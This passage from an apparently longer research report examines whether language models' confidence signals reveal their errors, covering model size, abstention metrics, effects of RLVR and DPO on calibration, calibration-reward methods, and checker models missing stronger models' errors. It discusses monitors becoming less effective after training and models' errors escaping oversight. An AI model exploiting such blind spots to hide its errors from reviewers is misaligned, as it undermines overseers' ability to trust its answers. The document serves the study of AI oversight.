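Comparing the two Qwen models doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the 30B model is a mixture of experts, which uses only part of its network for each token. Differences between families can also outweigh differences in size. GLM-4, with 9B parameters, was less accurate than Gemma 3 12B (77% against 82%) but had a slightly higher AUROC (0.792 against 0.786).

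A much larger test showed a clearer gain. Yan and Guo (2026), in *Chinese Decision*, trained models with 0.8B, 2B and 4B parameters to choose among listed options, and scored each on about 300,000 decisions in Chinese, two-thirds of them medical. Each model made more than 40,000 errors, so chance differences between the test questions should matter little. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures, assuming a checker flags the least confident 20% of decisions.

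| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy on the most confident 80% | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 83.1% | 0.27% | 92.5% | 65% | 10.9% |
| 2B | 84.1% | 0.64% | 93.2% | 66% | 11.3% |
| 4B | 86.0% | 1.00% | 94.7% | 70% | 11.9% |

Yan and Guo conclude that the larger models rank their own errors better, despite having higher ECE. Their evidence is that the excess area under the risk-coverage curve, compared with a perfect ranking, fell from 1.89% to 1.48%. That excess shrinks as errors become rarer even if the ranking is no better, so it exaggerates the gain. The detection rate also exaggerates the gain, because the false-alarm rate rose too. At the smallest model's false-alarm rate, the 4B model would catch roughly 66% to 69% of its errors, compared with 65% for the smallest model, so the improvement seems real but small.

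The evidence for the rise in ECE is weaker. Yan and Guo corrected each model's confidence with one adjustment for all four subject areas, and in the smallest model, overconfidence in one area cancelled underconfidence in others. So its overall ECE was below 0.3%, although its ECE in each area was above 1%. They also trained a second set of three models that could extract names and other phrases from text. In that set, ECE fell from 0.43% to 0.14% as the models got larger, and ranking again improved.

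For small models, training may matter more than size. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) found that a 7B Qwen model verified its own answers better than a 1.5B one, but that an 8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was not similarly reliable. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), a 3B Qwen model gave wrong answers with high confidence more often than the 1.5B or 7B Qwen models did. After training aimed at self-knowledge, all three had an AUROC of about 0.75.

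ECE can mislead in comparisons between languages as well as between sizes. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, tested how well confidence separates true statements from false ones on six topics, each translated into eight languages. This tests knowledge more than self-knowledge, because the statements weren't the model's own answers. Their proposed confidence signal had an AUROC of 0.78 in English and only 0.58 in Hindi, yet its ECE was 0.16 in English and 0.06 in Hindi. By ECE alone, the signal would look best in Hindi, where it could barely separate true from false.

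*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) covers the widest range of sizes within a family, from Llama 3.1 8B to 70B and 405B, and reports that accuracy rises with size while the "MIRROR gap" doesn't shrink. But this gap is the difference in a model's accuracy between two ways of asking a question, one of which requires a bet. It doesn't measure whether the model bets more on its right answers. The paper's main results also conflict with its reported trends, since accuracy hardly rises (38.8%, 41.4% and 39.2%) and the 405B model has the smallest gap. The comparison therefore provides very little evidence about whether larger models recognise their errors.

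### Comparisons between families

Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, compared five models of different families, ranging from the 3B Ministral 3 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each model judged its own answers, and the researchers calculated its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to those judgements. They tried nine methods, including two that instead used only the probability of the answer's wording. The table gives each model's best result on each set of questions.

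| Questions | Accuracy, GPT-4.1 | Accuracy, Ministral 3B | AUROC, GPT-4.1 | AUROC, Ministral 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge that invites misconceptions | 74% | 40% | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Academic subjects | 64% | 36% | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Medical entrance exams | 45% | 22% | 0.67 | 0.74 |

AUROC showed no consistent trend across sizes, although Kapikiran and colleagues describe it as stable. It differed by 0.07 to 0.10 between these two models, with the larger one, GPT-4.1, ahead on the first set and behind on the other two. Choosing the best of nine methods after seeing the results also inflates both models' scores. With the simplest method, in which the model answers once and then judges that answer, GPT-4.1 again led on the first set and trailed on the other two, though by only 0.01 on the medical questions.

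GPT-4.1's lead on the misconception questions is some evidence against the earlier worry that a better model's most confident errors will be popular falsehoods. But this is only one comparison, and the two models differ in much besides size.

*SELFDOUBT* (2026) has more favourable results. It compared four confidence signals, and their AUROC generally rose with model size. The rise was steadiest for a signal that compares expressions of doubt in a model's written reasoning with its attempts to verify its work. That signal had an AUROC of 0.77 for Qwen3-4B and 0.84 for OpenAI's open model GPT OSS 120B. These results may differ from Kapikiran and colleagues' because a long chain of reasoning contains more evidence of possible errors than a single "true" or "false".

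Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, provide some support for this explanation. Before each problem, they asked 20 leading models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could solve it. Each model weighed its chances in writing and gave a yes-or-no verdict. On three of six benchmarks, a simple statistical model using surface features of that writing predicted success more accurately than the verdict did.

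Their main finding was that, on factual questions, the models largely agreed about which questions were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said they could answer. When one model said it could answer a question and another said it couldn't, this was almost no guide to which would do better, once the researchers had allowed for differences in overall accuracy. Mathematics seemed to be an exception only because the reasoning models solved the problem when asked whether they could solve it.

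A signal of general difficulty can still help a reviewer, since models make more errors on hard questions. But the signal might become less useful as models improve. If a new model answers most of the traditionally hard questions correctly but still reports low confidence on them, most of those warnings will be false alarms, and its remaining errors may be on questions that look easy. Moran and Whiting's results hint at this, because confidence tracked performance mainly on questions that nearly all the models got right or nearly all got wrong. On questions that divided the models, confidence was largely independent of performance. But their test is demanding, because a yes-or-no answer hides degrees of confidence, and a model may detect a mistake in a finished answer that it could not have predicted.

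### Withdrawing answers and declining to give them

An uncertain model can withdraw an answer or refuse to give one. Researchers can observe this without access to the model's token probabilities, so this kind of evidence covers more recent models.

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) analyses the test described earlier, in which 20 models could keep or withdraw each answer. Its main measure is the share of wrong answers a model withdraws minus the share of right answers it withdraws, or the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. On the 90 questions designed to test calibration, the way this difference changed with model size varied among three families. It rose from 17 points for GPT-5.4 nano to 22 for mini and 28 for the full model. It fell from 30 points for an 80B Qwen model to 22 at 235B and 11 at 480B. For Gemma it was between 16 and 19 points at every size from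 1B to 27B.

Cacioli takes this as evidence against a universal effect of size, but the evidence is weak because an accurate model makes few errors on 90 questions. A model with 90% accuracy would get nine wrong, and changing its decision about one of them would move the result by 11 points. The largest Qwen model is also specialized for coding. Across all five tasks with this design, it scored 31 points and the 80B model scored 30, so the decline disappears. GPT-5.4's scores still rise, from 5 points to 23 and then 28.

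The paper also describes the models' ranks for accuracy and self-monitoring as "largely inverted". However, the correlation it reports between the two measures is 0.16, so they are almost unrelated. It cites an earlier four-model study in support, but Cacioli has since corrected that study's scoring and withdrawn its finding of an inverse link. The study also could not have shown an effect of size, because all four models had between 7B and 9B parameters.

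The most up-to-date results come from a test of factual recall by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put 6,000 difficult questions to models that had no access to search or other tools. They told the models to answer only if confident, and that declining was better than being wrong. They define the hallucination rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined).

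The hallucination rate is calculated over the questions that a model didn't answer correctly. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a harder version of the test, Claude Fable 5.2 is the most accurate model, answering 79% of questions correctly. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has the next lowest, at 8%.

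Fable 5.2's hallucination rate is far higher, at about 57%. It failed to answer 21% of the questions correctly, and its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 67. That implies it gave wrong answers to about 12% of the questions, which is about 57% of those it didn't get right. The rate depends heavily on how often a model declines to answer, so it may not mean that the most accurate model is among the worst at recognising its errors.

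Suppose a model would get 60 of 100 questions right if it answered them all.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100% |
| Declines the 50 it is least confident about | 45 | 5 | 50 | 9% |
| Declines 90 at random | 6 | 4 | 90 | 4% |

The model's confidence in each answer doesn't change between the first two rows, so its AUROC doesn't either. Only the threshold for answering differs. In the last row, the model doesn't use its confidence at all, yet its hallucination rate is 4%, the same as that of the two Gemini models. The hallucination rate therefore doesn't establish whether a model can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. To find out, researchers would need the answers the model would have given to the questions it declined.

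Newer models do give fewer wrong answers on the test. When the benchmark launched in 2025, GPT-5 was one of the two most accurate models. It got 39% of questions right and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it gave a wrong answer to about half of all the questions. Fable 5.2 gives a wrong answer to about an eighth of the questions in a harder set.

Accurate self-knowledge is of little use if it doesn't affect what a model does. Wang gave 16 models tasks that they could attempt alone, hand to a tool or refer to a person. In subjects where they were weak, the models attempted the task alone and failed in 60% of cases on average, and telling them their own past scores made no difference. When a program made the decision instead, this fell to 14%. Part of the drop was automatic, because the program referred work in those same weak subjects to someone else.

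### Errors that models repeat

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, study a kind of error that a model's confidence hardly reveals. One of their contracts defines "Trademarks" as only the names on an attached list, and another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. The distributor therefore doesn't have to report a similar name that isn't on the list, but GPT-5.6 Terra got this wrong until it saw the definition. The reporting clause gives no sign that a familiar word has a special meaning.

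Wu and Xiao studied such errors under controlled conditions by inventing vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. Without the definitions, DeepSeek V4 Flash got 229 of 761 questions wrong. They then asked each question ten more times. On 93 of the 229, the model gave the same wrong answer all ten times, which they call a stable error. A majority vote was still wrong on 142 of the 229.

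On a subset of 456 questions, disagreement among the ten answers and low stated confidence each had an AUROC of about 0.62 for detecting DeepSeek's errors. On questions that depended on a familiar word with a new meaning, the AUROC was 0.56 for disagreement and 0.46 for low stated confidence, so neither signal was much use.

The stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, had an error rate of 18% on these vocabularies, compared with 29% for DeepSeek. But its advantage was much larger on some kinds of words than on others.

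| Error rate without the definition | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Words with their usual meaning | 15% | 4% |
| Invented words | 25% | 13% |
| Familiar words with a new meaning | 44% | 37% |

If the test had equal numbers of each kind, familiar words with new meanings would account for 52% of DeepSeek's errors and 68% of Astra's. This resembles the earlier example in which a model loses its plain errors faster than its subtle ones. Astra is the better model, but a larger share of its errors would fall in the class where DeepSeek's confidence was nearly useless. Astra's confidence may be better there, since the AUROC figures are only for DeepSeek.

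Any confidence signal would also be limited here, because no reader could be sure of the right answer from the clause alone. Wu and Xiao tested Jev, a model that reports its own confidence, on contract questions. Its AUROC was 0.64 without a short explanation drawn from the contract and 0.87 with it. Part of the rise may have come from the explanation changing which questions Jev got wrong. Still, a checker with the whole document has an advantage over one who relies on the model's confidence in an answer based on an excerpt.

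### Which signals improve, and at what sizes

The evidence for improvement is strongest for probabilities over a fixed list of options. Yan and Guo give strong evidence that, from under 1B to 4B parameters, larger models are better at ranking their wrong answers below their right ones, though it comes from one pair of related model sets and one benchmark. Xie and colleagues' results, which extend to 30B, make a gain likely on some tasks and doubtful on others. When models judge their own free-form answers, gains with size depend on the confidence signal and the model family, and nobody has shown a regular trend. Keep-or-withdraw decisions and refusals can't settle the question, because they depend on both how well a model ranks its answers and how willing it is to commit to them.

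None of these studies shows that confidence generally becomes less reliable as models grow, either. The few reported declines come from single tasks, small samples or measures of something else. For now, a buyer who chooses the larger of two models can reasonably expect fewer errors, but should test how well its confidence identifies them before relying on it.

Researchers have barely studied this question in the strongest models of late 2026. Moran and Whiting point out that not every provider reveals full token probabilities, so outsiders often have to rely on a model's stated confidence. These models also make too few errors on standard tests with exact answers to give researchers much to measure. A convincing study would need several sizes or generations of model from one developer, the same confidence signal for each, and questions hard enough to produce hundreds of genuine errors from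 the best model. Developers could run such a study most easily because they have the token probabilities and the intermediate versions of their models.

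## What reinforcement learning does to a model's confidence

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) makes this kind of comparison between GPT-4 before and after post-training, which included RLHF. OpenAI gave both versions multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a large set of exam questions, and compared the probability the model assigned to each option with how often that option was right. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 before post-training, which is close to perfect calibration, and 0.074 afterward. RLHF also made GPT-4 much more accurate on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

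The same pattern appears in open models. According to *DiCal* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B is well calibrated on MMLU before post-training and overconfident afterwards. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared a Mistral base model with two models built from it. One was trained to imitate example answers, and the other had that training and was then trained on preferences between answers. Only the model trained on preferences was badly miscalibrated.

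These findings are all about calibration, so they don't show whether the models' errors became harder to find. The GPT-4 figures even include the options that GPT-4 didn't choose.

### Stretched scales and lost information

Suppose a model gives four answers, two right and two wrong, and is initially more confident in both right answers than in either wrong one. The last two columns show two ways training could make it overconfident.

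| Answer | Before training | Stretched scale | Lost information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (right) | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 2 (right) | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 3 (wrong) | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 4 (wrong) | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| **Brier score** | 0.075 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| **AUROC** | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Both columns have an average confidence of 0.96 and half the answers right, so both have an ECE of 0.46 if all four answers fall in one group. When training has only stretched the scale, the answers stay in the same order of confidence. With enough graded answers, a developer could then learn that this model's 0.99 corresponds to an original 0.90 and its 0.95 to 0.40, and recover all the original confidences.

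Recalibration can't recover information that training has destroyed. Answers 1 and 3 now have the same confidence, as do answers 2 and 4, and one answer in each pair is wrong. The best correction gives all four a confidence of 0.5. This reduces the ECE to zero and the Brier score to 0.25, but a reviewer can't use these confidences to decide which answers to check.

Stretching a model's confidence scores leaves AUROC unchanged, while losing information about which answers are right usually lowers it, so AUROC is the better guide to which of the two happened. It isn't conclusive, because training also changes the answers. If a model learns to correct only the errors it already doubted, its AUROC can fall even though its confidence in every other answer stays the same.

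The damage also depends on which measure of confidence the checker sees. If one answer has a probability of 0.9999 and another 0.9995, a developer with access to the token probabilities can rank them, but a user who sees "100%" for both can't.

### Why rewards push confidence up

Pretraining uses the log score, which is a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model's evidence supports a 60% chance that answer A is right and a 40% chance that answer B is. If the model gives A a probability of p and B a probability of 1 − p, its expected penalty is −0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.6.

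Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B is right the other 40%, a model that answers A with probability p and B otherwise has an expected reward of 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p. This is highest at p = 1, so the best policy is to answer A every time. Anyone who reads the model's probabilities as confidence will then see 100% for an answer that is right 60% of the time.

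*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives a short general proof that a model can maximize its expected reward by putting all the probability on one correct response. Let π(y) be the probability that the model produces response y to a given question. The expected reward is the sum of π(y) over the correct responses, which is a linear function of the probabilities. The possible sets of probabilities form a shape with flat sides, and each corner puts all the probability on one response. A linear function on such a shape reaches its maximum at a corner, which here is any corner whose response is correct.

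Ma and colleagues prove that a model earns no extra reward for keeping its probability spread out. Their conclusion that every optimal model puts all its probability on one response is too strong, because a model that splits its probability evenly between two correct responses also earns the full reward.

The proof also doesn't establish whether information is lost. In the example of answers A and B, training might start from calibrated probabilities and follow the exact gradient on each question separately. If the better answer then started at 90% on one question and 60% on another, both probabilities would approach 100% and the gap between them would shrink, but the first would always stay higher. Real training, however, relies on a few sampled responses and adjusts weights that all questions share, so it can scramble the order.

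Training on preferences has a similar effect. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes pairs of answers, one preferred to the other, and adjusts the model without the separate reward model that RLHF uses. The penalty for each pair is

−log σ(β log ρ),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), β is a constant that developers often set to 0.1, and ρ is how many times larger the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the other's has become since training began. The penalty starts at 0.69 and is still 0.22 when ρ reaches a million, so if a pair has only one recorded preference, the model can always gain by pushing the two answers further apart.

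In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) call the result preference collapse. If 70% of people prefer one answer to another, the trained model may choose it nearly every time. They found the same pattern in multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one letter whether or not it is correct.

In RLHF, the reward model can make overconfidence worse. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models tend to give higher scores to answers that state high confidence, regardless of the answers' quality. If stating 100% confidence raises the score equally for right and wrong answers, the model scores highest by stating it every time, and its stated confidence then doesn't help a reader tell which answers are right.

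Like the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticise, a pass-or-fail reward also discourages a model from admitting ignorance, because "I don't know" earns the same zero as a wrong answer. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used RLVR method, the model answers each question several times and training reinforces the responses that score above the group's average. Suppose the model answers a question eight times, with one lucky guess, three wrong guesses and four responses of "I don't know". The average reward is 0.125, so training makes the lucky guess more likely and discourages each "I don't know" as strongly as each wrong guess.

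Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a threshold t and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. An answer with a chance p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which is positive only if p is above t. This makes "I don't know" worthwhile again when p is below t, but it doesn't reward finer distinctions among the answers the model gives.

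### One model trained three ways

In the most direct comparison of training methods, Xie and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-4B on the same data with DPO, GRPO and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model imitates correct answers. The last column is approximate because it applies the earlier formula for undetected errors, averaged over all thresholds, to the study's mean results.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Average undetected error rate |
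|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 | 5.7% |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 | 5.0% |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 | 4.9% |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 | 3.4% |

DPO made the model more accurate and lowered its ECE, but its confidence became slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A developer who tracked only accuracy and ECE would have missed this. The DPO model still leaves fewer undetected errors than the starting model because it makes fewer errors.

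Nearly all of the fall in AUROC comes from one of the seven tasks, school mathematics, where it dropped from 0.773 to 0.629. The average over the other six barely changed, from 0.812 to 0.811. On the mathematics questions, accuracy rose from 92.5% to 93.8% and ECE improved from 0.069 to 0.047, even though the model's confidence became much less useful for finding its errors.

Correcting the errors that were easiest to detect would not fully explain the drop in AUROC after DPO. If the test was the standard version, with 1,319 questions, the model made about 99 errors before training and 82 after. Removing the 17 most detectable errors would have lowered AUROC only to about 0.72. So either the confidence signal got worse or DPO replaced some detectable errors with less detectable ones.

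GRPO left AUROC almost unchanged, and Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE after GRPO to the rise in accuracy. SFT raised AUROC on all seven tasks. Rescaling confidence scores without changing their order can't raise AUROC, so SFT must have added information to the scores as well as correcting their scale.

This experiment doesn't measure the damage from the first round of reinforcement learning, because Qwen3-4B had already been through it. SFT's gains also may not carry over to other tasks, because the training data covered the same seven tasks as the test and included practice at judging answers.

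SFT also needed suitable examples. When Xie and colleagues trained the model on the original solutions to the mathematics problems, its accuracy on those problems fell to 83.1%, but training on the model's own correct solutions raised accuracy to 94.6%.

SFT made it easier to control how many answers to check. Xie and colleagues built a system that looks up documents whenever the model's confidence in a trivia answer is below a threshold. With the starting model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions looked up only from 25% to 31%, because most of its confidences were near 0 or 1. After SFT, the same change raised the share from 2% to 84%. When both versions looked up about a fifth of the questions, each gained around eight percentage points in accuracy.

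Xiao and colleagues also used fine-tuning to recalibrate models after preference training, and cut ECE from 14–20% to 2–7%. They argue that above some critical accuracy, a model can't be perfectly calibrated. But a developer can keep all of a model's answers and replace every confidence score with the model's overall accuracy, which brings ECE to zero however accurate the model is. Any trade-off must therefore come from the fine-tuning method or from wanting confidence to be informative as well as calibrated.

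### Training on automatic tests

When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO, the model's mean confidence, taken from token probabilities, rose from 0.88 to 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to 0.001. Shrinking every gap between confidences by about 60% would reduce the variance just as much without changing their order, so the drop doesn't establish that information was lost.

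Three other studies report AUROC figures for plain RLVR, which they used as a baseline for their own methods. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained two models from the company Cohere in *CALIBER*. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-8B in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, and Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) used Llama, Qwen and Mistral models in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*.

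| Study | Model and questions | Confidence signal | AUROC before RLVR | AUROC after RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | Token probabilities | 0.776 | 0.749 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | Stated | 0.609 | 0.532 |
| Finlay and colleagues | 7B, mathematics | Stated | 0.644 | 0.502 |
| Finlay and colleagues | 30B, mathematics | Stated | 0.609 | 0.528 |
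| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | Stated | 0.719 | 0.732 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, other subjects | Stated | 0.657 | 0.642 |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama, factual questions | Agreement | 0.747 | 0.767 |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen, factual questions | Agreement | 0.788 | 0.782 |
| Yu and colleagues | Mistral, factual questions | Agreement | 0.743 | 0.748 |

(Ma and colleagues print 0.796 for the first figure, but their results for the five benchmarks average 0.776.)

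Stated confidence suffered most, though not in every study. Finlay and colleagues' 7B model is the clearest case of lost information. Its ECE hardly changed, from 0.208 to 0.211, but its AUROC fell to chance. Its accuracy after training was 78.9%, so its ECE equals the gap between its accuracy and 100%, as we would expect if it stated 100% confidence in nearly every answer. This probably happened because GRPO reinforces the whole of a successful response, including the stated confidence. Whichever statement of confidence most often accompanies right answers then becomes more common on all questions.

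On trivia questions, which weren't part of the training, the same model's AUROC fell only from 0.763 to 0.674. Token probabilities became slightly less informative in Ma and colleagues' mathematics tests, and agreement among repeated answers stayed almost as informative as before in Yu and colleagues' study. On the three coding benchmarks Ma and colleagues tried, average AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.77 after plain GRPO. So RLVR can ruin one of a model's confidence signals while leaving its errors just as easy to detect by some other means. The loss most affects people who see only what the model states.

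Ma and colleagues are more pessimistic. They trained a small classifier to predict errors from statistics of the model's token probabilities, and its AUROC on mathematics was only 0.575. They infer that RLVR had distorted the model's internal representation. But the model's own token-based confidence had an AUROC of 0.749 on the same questions. The classifier therefore failed to use information that was available, and its poor result reflects its own weakness more than any damage from RLVR.

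### Rewarding accurate confidence

If the reward ignores confidence, an obvious remedy is to include it. RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards) has the model state a confidence c after each answer, and gives it a reward of

y − (c − y)²,

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The subtracted part is the Brier penalty. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is highest at c = p, where it equals p − p(1 − p) = p². Since p² grows with p, the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right, and then stating its true chance.

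Ma and colleagues argue that accuracy and calibration can still conflict during training. Suppose a model is overconfident, and its low-confidence responses are more often wrong. Making those responses more frequent would reduce its average overconfidence but also make it less accurate. Their method, DCPO, therefore trains the reasoning and answer only for correctness, and the stated confidence only for calibration. The target for the stated confidence combines whether the given answer is right with the share of all the model's answers to that question that are right.

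In one study's tests on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, accuracy was 33% with RLCR, 40% with GRPO when the model also had to state its confidence, and 42% with DCPO. The competition has only 30 problems, and other studies found that RLCR caused little or no loss of accuracy on the type of questions used in training. RLCR was 0.3 percentage points less accurate than plain RLVR for Finlay and colleagues' 7B model and 1.2 points more accurate in Wang and colleagues' mathematics tests. The loss can be larger on other types of questions. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Finlay and colleagues' 30B model was right 43% of the time after RLCR and 60% after plain RLVR.

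Finlay and colleagues' method, CALIBER, has the model state its confidence before it reasons and again after it answers. The target for the first estimate is the share of the model's attempts at the question that succeed, and the target for the second is whether that answer is right.

Wang and colleagues address a different problem, which is that untrained reasoning models mostly state a few high confidence values. In the three models they tested, fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 0.5. A model in reinforcement learning learns only from the values it tries, so it rarely learns that a lower value would have earned more reward. Their method, CalibSFT, first fine-tunes the model on examples with a wide range of confidences. For instance, if 30 of 50 attempts at a question succeed, the model learns to state 0.8 after a right answer and 0.3 after a wrong one.

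The table shows the ECE and AUROC of stated confidence on mathematics, which all the methods used for training, and on other subjects. The DCPO results come from a simplified version that Finlay and colleagues built for their comparison. Their figures for other subjects are averages over three sets of questions.

| Training | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other subjects | AUROC, other subjects |
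|---|---|---|---|---|
| **7B model, Finlay and colleagues** | | | | |
| None | 0.208 | 0.644 | 0.472 | 0.646 |
| Plain RLVR | 0.211 | 0.502 | 0.572 | 0.601 |
| RLCR | 0.092 | 0.753 | 0.285 | 0.690 |
| DCPO, simplified | 0.059 | 0.780 | 0.269 | 0.686 |
| CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.157 | 0.688 |
| **Qwen3-8B, Wang and colleagues** | | | | |
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT alone | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
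| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

All these calibration methods improved both the scale and the ranking on mathematics, but the gains in ranking were much smaller on other subjects. CALIBER's ECE on those subjects was little more than half of RLCR's, but their AUROC was almost the same, so either would be about equally useful to a reviewer choosing which answers to read. CalibSFT alone nearly halved ECE on other subjects but lowered AUROC, so its confidence matched its accuracy better on average but was less useful for finding errors.

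The most extreme example is a simplified version of another method, CoCA, in which the model states its confidence only before it reasons. In Finlay and colleagues' tests of this version on mathematics, the 30B model stated nearly the same confidence for every problem. Its ECE was 0.023, almost the lowest of any method, but its AUROC was 0.508.

Wang and colleagues report that during one RLCR run ECE fell but AUROC did not rise, which they attribute to the narrow range of starting confidences. In their final results, however, RLCR without CalibSFT raised average AUROC on mathematics from 0.719 to 0.824. Starting from CalibSFT improved the AUROC of all five confidence-training methods they tried, on mathematics and on other subjects.

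### Making wrong answers disagree

Yu and colleagues' method, CSR, uses agreement among repeated answers instead of stated confidence. It groups the answers by meaning and calculates confidence from how spread out they are. If eight answers all mean the same thing, the confidence is 1. If they split evenly between two meanings, it is 0.5, and if all eight differ in meaning, it is 0.125.

During training, CSR adds a reward for right answers that agree with the other attempts and for wrong answers that disagree with them. Suppose three of eight attempts are wrong. If all three give the same wrong answer, each agrees with two of the other seven attempts and earns 5/7 of this reward. If they give three different wrong answers, each earns all of it. Ordinary RLVR gives a wrong answer zero whether or not the model repeats it. The added reward is meant to make the model's errors less consistent,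 so that they no longer look like well-founded answers.

For the Llama model, AUROC rose from 0.705 to 0.913 on the type of question used in training, and from an average of 0.762 to 0.808 on three other sets. ECE on those three sets fell from 0.132 to 0.111. CSR had a higher AUROC than both the starting model and plain RLVR in all three model families and on all four sets of questions, with the same confidence signal used for all three. Yu and colleagues also report large gains over RLCR, but they measured RLCR by its stated confidence, so that comparison partly reflects the difference between signals.

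This is the best evidence here that training can make errors easier to detect on types of questions it didn't use, though the gains were much smaller on those. Llama was less accurate with CSR than with plain RLVR, answering 27% of the training-type questions correctly instead of 31%. The checker also has to sample several answers to every question to see whether they agree.

### An agent that mostly learned the base rate

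An agent that acts over many steps needs a slightly different kind of confidence, an estimate of the chance that its whole attempt will succeed. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a 7B Qwen model to state this estimate at every step of household tasks in a text-based game. The reward included a Brier term that compared each estimate with whether the attempt succeeded.

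Four versions of the reward cut ECE from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, and the Brier score from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054. Only 5.7% of all the agent's steps belonged to successful attempts. An agent that stated 5.7% confidence at every step would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.057 × 0.943 = 0.054, about as good as the worst of the four. Even for the best version, learning this base rate could account for about 95% of the improvement in the Brier score. Hathidara acknowledges that much of the gain came from this, and relies on AUROC and on the success rate of the most confident steps to show that the agent had learned more.

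AUROC over the first three steps did rise, from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790. Hathidara then separated two skills that this figure combines: recognising which tasks the agent will probably fail, and recognising which of several attempts at the same task is going badly. Training mainly helped the agent recognise difficult tasks sooner. AUROC measured before the agent had received any feedback from the game rose from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700. Hathidara found no clear improvement when comparing only attempts at the same task. In a second game, this comparison showed an average gain of 0.07 over the first three steps, but the gain disappeared over the full attempt.

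In separate experiments on recorded attempts, training made the model's stated confidence a better predictor of success but made the certainty of its token probabilities a worse one. Before training, token certainty was the better predictor in all three environments. After training, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.722 in one text game and 0.850 in a simulated shop, while token certainty fell to 0.399 and 0.430, so a monitor that still relied on it would have done worse than chance. In those two environments, the model's token probabilities had become more certain on the steps that led to failure.

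## Whether other models can find a stronger model's errors

A developer who can't rely on a model's own confidence can use a second model to check its answers. How often the second model catches a mistake depends on its ability and on the kinds of mistakes the first model makes.

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used 15 models, GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2B to 72B parameters, both to answer questions and to check answers. The 4,444 questions came from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, academic knowledge and verbal reasoning. Each model answered each question 64 times. From each set of 64, the researchers drew eight answers, four right and four wrong where possible, and showed them to every checker without the reference answer. The checker wrote out its reasoning and ended with a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect".

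Checkers were less likely to reject a wrong answer when a better model had written it. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Nearly every checker showed the same pattern, in all three subject areas.

### Why the stronger models' errors got through

Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that weak models make obvious mistakes. In one problem, two people each choose one of the first six primes, and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. Llama-3.1-8B correctly stated that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, then counted that case as even and concluded that the sum is always even. A checker can spot the contradiction without solving the problem. When a stronger model overlooks a case, it tends to reason consistently from there, which leaves no contradiction for a checker to find.

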